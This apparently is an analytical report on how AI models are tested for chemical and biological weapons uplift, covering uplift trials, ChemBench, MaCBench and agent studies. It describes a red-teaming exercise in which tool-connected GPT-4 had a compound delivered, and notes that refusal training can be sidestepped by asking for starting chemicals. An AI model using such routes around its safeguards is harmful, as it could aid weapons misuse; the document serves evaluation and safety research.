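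The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both in plans that people wrote with the model from scratch and in plans that they revised with it. The chemistry results did not meet this standard, and the graders found no gain in technical quality. Yet they rated the model's chemistry instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of cases. This is strong evidence against inferring technical uplift from the quality of a model's teaching. The search engine may have supplied much of the same information, or participants may have been unable to make good use of what the model told them. The study can't separate these explanations.

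Some non-technical parts of the chemistry plans, such as their practical organization, did improve after groups revised them with the model. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the extra four hours may explain some or all of the improvement.

Technical specialists estimated that the AI-assisted chemistry plans had, on average, about an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and about the same chance of causing mass casualties. In the historical plots those figures were 55% and 3%. The plots may have involved simpler means, but the mismatch suggests that the specialists' estimates are more useful for comparing groups than for judging absolute danger. Nobody carried out a plan, so the study provides no evidence about production itself.

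#### The biology studies

Hong and colleagues tested production with a harmless stand-in for making a virus. Their 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and one group could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers supplied the materials, so difficulty acquiring them cannot explain the low numbers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

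AI may still have helped participants in the trial. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later statistical analysis estimated the typical benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. One result also weakens the case that tacit knowledge is a barrier. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it.

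Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift on computer-based tasks. Some participants spent up to 13 hours on a single problem. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. However, the tasks came from biology benchmarks, some of which models already did well on, and models working alone often outscored the novices using them. The study therefore shows that a novice can obtain much of a model's test performance, which is still far from a finished product. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

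The laboratory result is dated because far more capable models have appeared since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Can biological tests stand in for chemical ones?

Many developers test biological risk much more thoroughly than chemical risk. Beam's developer ran an uplift study for biology but assessed chemistry with WMDP-Chemistry. All five automated weapons tests that Anthropic lists for Claude Mythos 5.1 are biological. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on specialists who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help and then rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the exercise provides little evidence about chemical uplift.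 *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar difference between a virology trial with a control group and a chemistry assessment based on the opinions of two experts.

*Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that biological risk can stand in for chemical risk only as long as the two rise together. Chemical weapons differ from biological ones in their starting materials, supply chains and signs of production. Chemical capability could therefore rise without triggering a warning under a combined category like OpenAI's.

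Separate tests would also need to measure more than knowledge of dangerous substances. A model may know that a compound is toxic but be unable to plan its synthesis, work out why a reaction failed or adapt a process from a flask to a larger vessel. An attacker is more likely to lack those skills than knowledge of what is toxic, and questions about hazardous chemicals might not test them. Evaluators can study many of these abilities with harmless compounds. *onepot-Bench 0* tests whether models can predict the outcomes of reactions, and separately measures which synthesis requests they refuse. It says that work on evaluating chemical capabilities remains limited and that the field arguably has no universally accepted benchmark.

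The usual reply is that biology deserves priority because a pandemic could do far more harm. A pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, whereas the harm from a chemical is limited by how much somebody makes and releases. However, of 89 biological plots in the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 23 led to the use of an agent and none caused 100 casualties, while 11 of the chemical plots did. But the concern about biology is mainly about the worst case, a pandemic, and past plots are a poor guide to that risk because none has caused one.

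The reply is a good reason to spend more on biological tests, but it doesn't make their results valid for chemistry. Gupta and colleagues tested the same model in all four fields and found material uplift only for radiological weapons, so a developer that had tested only biology would have missed it.

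## What does Jablonka say such tests can and cannot show?

In his own statements, Jablonka says that language models beat chemists on exam-style questions and that chemists should use them with care. In a paper with two colleagues, he is more critical of ChemBench, his own test, and says it is hard to pinpoint which skills it measures. Neither his post about the study nor the university's releases mention weapons or regulation. He is a co-author of a long review that has a detailed section on misuse, but a colleague was the main author of that section.

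### In his own name

In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka says he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as everyone else in exams, and suggests that research groups should perhaps be just as eager to use the models, given their "superhuman" results. He also thinks that if models do this well on the exams universities give their students, chemists need to reconsider what those exams test.

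These lessons are in tension, since under the first a high score is a sign of usefulness in research, while under the second it is unclear what the score means. A professor can expect students with good grades to have other abilities, such as planning an experiment or noticing a mistake, but nobody can assume the same of a model with a high score.

In the university's release, Jablonka told Körner that confident wrong answers "can lead to problems in sensitive areas of research." He did not say which areas. He was talking about NMR predictions and the practical use of AI in chemistry, so the remark is not evidence of a view on weapons. He described AI as a valuable tool that supports chemists rather than replacing them.

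Jablonka also has professional ties to people who work on AI risk. He discloses in several papers that OpenAI has paid him as a contractor in its red-teaming network, a group of outside experts who probe models for dangerous behavior. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, recommended €786,060 over two years for a benchmark led by Jablonka that tests whether AI agents can work out the structures of organic molecules. The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't show what Jablonka thinks about chemical weapons.

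### Misuse in the 2025 review

The review, *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), has nine authors and covers language models and similar systems, from training data to ethics. According to the list of contributions, Anagha Aneesh was the primary contributor to the safety section, while Jablonka led the project and edited every section. He therefore shares responsibility for the text, but it would be wrong to quote its claims as his personal opinions.

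Alampara and colleagues begin the safety section of their review with the "information access" threat model, which comes from research on biological risks and concerns the knowledge a model might give malicious novices. They think that models may not create new risks by themselves but can amplify existing ones, and they cite a study in which language models generated synthesis routes for explosives and nerve agents. However, they point to much the same barriers as the OPCW's working group: controlled starting chemicals, laboratory access and tacit knowledge. They conclude that the risks are serious but might remain manageable with safeguards.

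Much of the evidence for this comes from biology. OpenAI studied how GPT-4 affected experts and students at five stages of creating a biological threat, and found that a lack of laboratory access and expertise limited them more than a lack of information. The review draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic's small planning trial had found uplift with that model. The review also notes that OpenAI's Deep Research system had made modest progress on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, and that OpenAI rated its risk as medium, lower than that of the later ChatGPT Agent.

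The authors also warn that models could act as "force multipliers" for malicious people if they make it even slightly easier to build a weapon. Their main example is a red-teaming exercise in which testers connected GPT-4 to tools for finding molecules, planning syntheses, searching the literature and checking what was for sale. The testers found purchasable chemicals similar to a given compound and had one delivered to a home address.

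The exercise shows that a model with tools can help someone use chemical knowledge to get a compound delivered, which no ChemBench question tests. The review goes too far in saying it proved that people can get around the practical constraints. The testers used a harmless leukemia drug, so ordering it did not test the controls on nerve agent precursors, and nobody had to make anything.

Some of the dangers in the review don't require a malicious user. A model may invent a reaction or safety procedure, or its knowledge may be out of date. An undergraduate might not recognize the mistake and could get hurt. Jablonka has a similar worry about confident errors. Another concern is that an outsider could hack into a connected, automated laboratory whose AI system can design hazardous compounds. The review cites a forecast of superhuman AI hacking by 2027 and describes the infrastructure as inadequately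 secured.

### Safeguards and regulation

The review finds weaknesses in all the main technical safeguards:

- Red teaming finds problems only after developers have trained a model, and it depends on the cases that testers think of.
- "Unlearning" tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, but chemists cannot easily define that knowledge. Bleach is an ordinary household product that becomes dangerous in the wrong mixture. Removing too much also makes the model less useful.
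- Alignment training can teach a model to refuse a request for a known toxin, but a user might still get it to suggest the starting chemicals.
- Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, but its tools are not yet reliable enough to make models safer.

The authors also discuss ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry that blocks known controlled substances. Its refusals depend on a web search that it runs after receiving the request, so the protection is not part of the underlying model.

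Alampara and colleagues propose first regulating a narrow class of "advanced chemical models", which could include models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. This would spare low-risk research the burden of compliance. They also want an independent International Artificial Intelligence Oversight organization that could require approval before high-risk AI research begins. Countries would allow international trade in AI products only if the organization had certified them. Developers would have to publish their red-teaming results and, for high-stakes uses, submit to outside safety audits.

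The review describes a threat from general models that make public information easier to use, but a narrow rule based on sensitive training data could miss those models. The proposed audits would cover them better. The review does not explain how countries would agree on the new organization or what would happen to models that anyone can already download.

### What a ChemBench score measures

The safety section does not use ChemBench scores as evidence of danger. Elsewhere, the review cites ChemBench to support its statement that the language models behind AI research agents have limited chemical knowledge. A few months earlier, Jablonka had called models superhuman on the same test. Both descriptions can be correct, because "superhuman" only compares the models with the chemists who took the test.

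Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*. They distinguish representational measurements, which capture a property that exists whether or not anyone measures it, such as length or mass, from pragmatic ones, which get their meaning from the test itself and are useful mainly for comparison, like school grades. They consider ChemBench pragmatic. For its first version, they collected varied questions from sources such as university exams, which makes it "difficult to pinpoint the skills" that the test measures. Researchers can use ChemBench to compare models, but the comparison does not necessarily reveal anything deeper about them.

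Even comparisons between models depend on how researchers score the answers. If a question has three correct options and a model selects only two, one scoring rule gives partial credit and another gives none. Alampara and colleagues rescored ChemBench's multiple-choice questions under several such rules, and also changed the weight of topics and of difficult questions. The ranking of the models changed, so a claim that one model is better at chemistry than another may reflect the choice of scoring rule.

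Averages can mislead too. The authors imagine a test with unreliable answers, where even experts can reach only 40%, and a clean test where a near-perfect score is possible. A model that improves from 35% to 38% on the first test has closed 60% of the gap to the highest achievable score (the paper gives 15%, apparently an arithmetic slip). A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the second has closed about half the gap, but its gain raises a simple average more. If some answers to ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions are disputable, the highest achievable score on them could be well below 100%, and a small rise could be a bigger improvement than it appears.

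The paper also helps explain why published ChemBench scores are hard to reconcile. Many benchmarks for language models do not specify how to extract a model's answer or how to handle refusals, and the authors say this makes results from different studies practically incomparable. They add that many materials science benchmarks are effectively abandoned after publication and that their leaderboards become stale. A year later, the ChemBench leaderboard on TakeOverBench was also stale.

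Their remedy is to use several kinds of evaluation. Red teaming, for example, is harder to scale and compare than a benchmark, but it can uncover abilities that nobody thought to test. They also propose "evaluation cards", documents in which the makers of a test record what it measures, how they score it and its known flaws.

### MaCBench

Jablonka's group tried to build a more specific test with MaCBench, which has more than 1,100 tasks that combine images and text. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024), Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision on reading scientific literature, understanding experiments and interpreting data. They made many of the images themselves by photographing laboratory setups and plotting experimental results. They also varied one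 feature of a task at a time to find out why models failed.

Average accuracies on pairs of related tasks show how far performance fell when a task required more than recognition:

| Easier task | Accuracy | Harder task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize laboratory equipment | 77% | Compare the hazards of two similar setups | 46% |
| Match a hand-drawn molecule to its SMILES string | 80% | Name the relationship between two isomers (molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements) | 24% |
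| Find the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 74% | Rank the peaks by height | 28% |
| Count the kinds of atom in a crystal | 85% | Identify the crystal's symmetry group | 45% |

A single overall score would hide these differences. When the experimenters gave models the same diffraction peaks as text instead of a picture, performance rose by nearly 35%, so some of the failures came from trouble reading the image rather than gaps in chemical knowledge.

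The researchers counted Google search results for each crystal structure to check whether the models were repeating what they had seen in training. Models did better on structures that appeared more often online, even when they only had to count the kinds of atom. Jablonka said in the release he wrote with Körner that this suggests models sometimes rely on pattern recognition rather than scientific understanding. That is reasonable, but well-known crystals may also have simpler structures, which would make them easier for any reader.

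Alampara and colleagues found a gap between models' ability to recognize laboratory equipment and their ability to judge hazards. From this they infer that current models cannot fill the gaps in tacit knowledge that people often discuss in connection with biological safety. That claim bears directly on the weapons debate, but the experiment is too narrow to support it. Judging photographs of a laboratory is only one part of practical skill, and a model that misreads a photograph might still give good advice to someone who describes the problem in words. The experiment also used models from 2024, and image understanding has improved since.

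### AI agents in simulated laboratories

The group's most ambitious evaluation looks at how models reach their answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, covers more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two kinds of "scaffold", the software that lets a model call tools and see the results.

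In one task, the agent has to identify metal ions in an unknown solution, as students do in introductory chemistry. It can add reagents, heat the sample, perform flame tests and observe colors or solids that form. The software calculates each result from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, so careless experiments use it up. The easiest version has three to five possible ions with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways.

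Agents did well when they carried out a well-defined computer workflow with guidance. But on the hardest versions of ion identification and of working out a molecule from its spectra, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. In these two fields, the chance that an agent would succeed on all of four to six attempts at the same task was below 5%. An agent can have a respectable average and still be very unreliable, since one that succeeds on half of its independent attempts would succeed four times in a row only about 6% of the time.

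The researchers then labeled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. In 68% of the runs, an agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Agents revised a belief after evidence had contradicted it in only 26% of the runs. A test that checks only the final answer would not detect any of these problems.

One reason for caution about these figures is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, did the labeling. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time in a check of 25 runs. The study also compares agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning that working chemists may not always meet either. Much stronger models have come out since, so the percentages are no guide to today's best agents.

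Ríos-García and colleagues also found some support for question-and-answer tests. They wrote short questions about the specific facts and kinds of inference that each field required. A model's reasoning ability, as estimated from these questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole. With only three models, it is hard to separate reasoning ability from other differences between them.) The knowledge questions also showed that two of the three models effectively lacked the knowledge they needed for synthesis planning and for working out structures from spectra.

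Short questions can therefore help predict practical performance if researchers write them for a particular task and check them against results on that task. The ChemBench team did not design its questions that way, and nobody could safely run the same check for making a chemical weapon.
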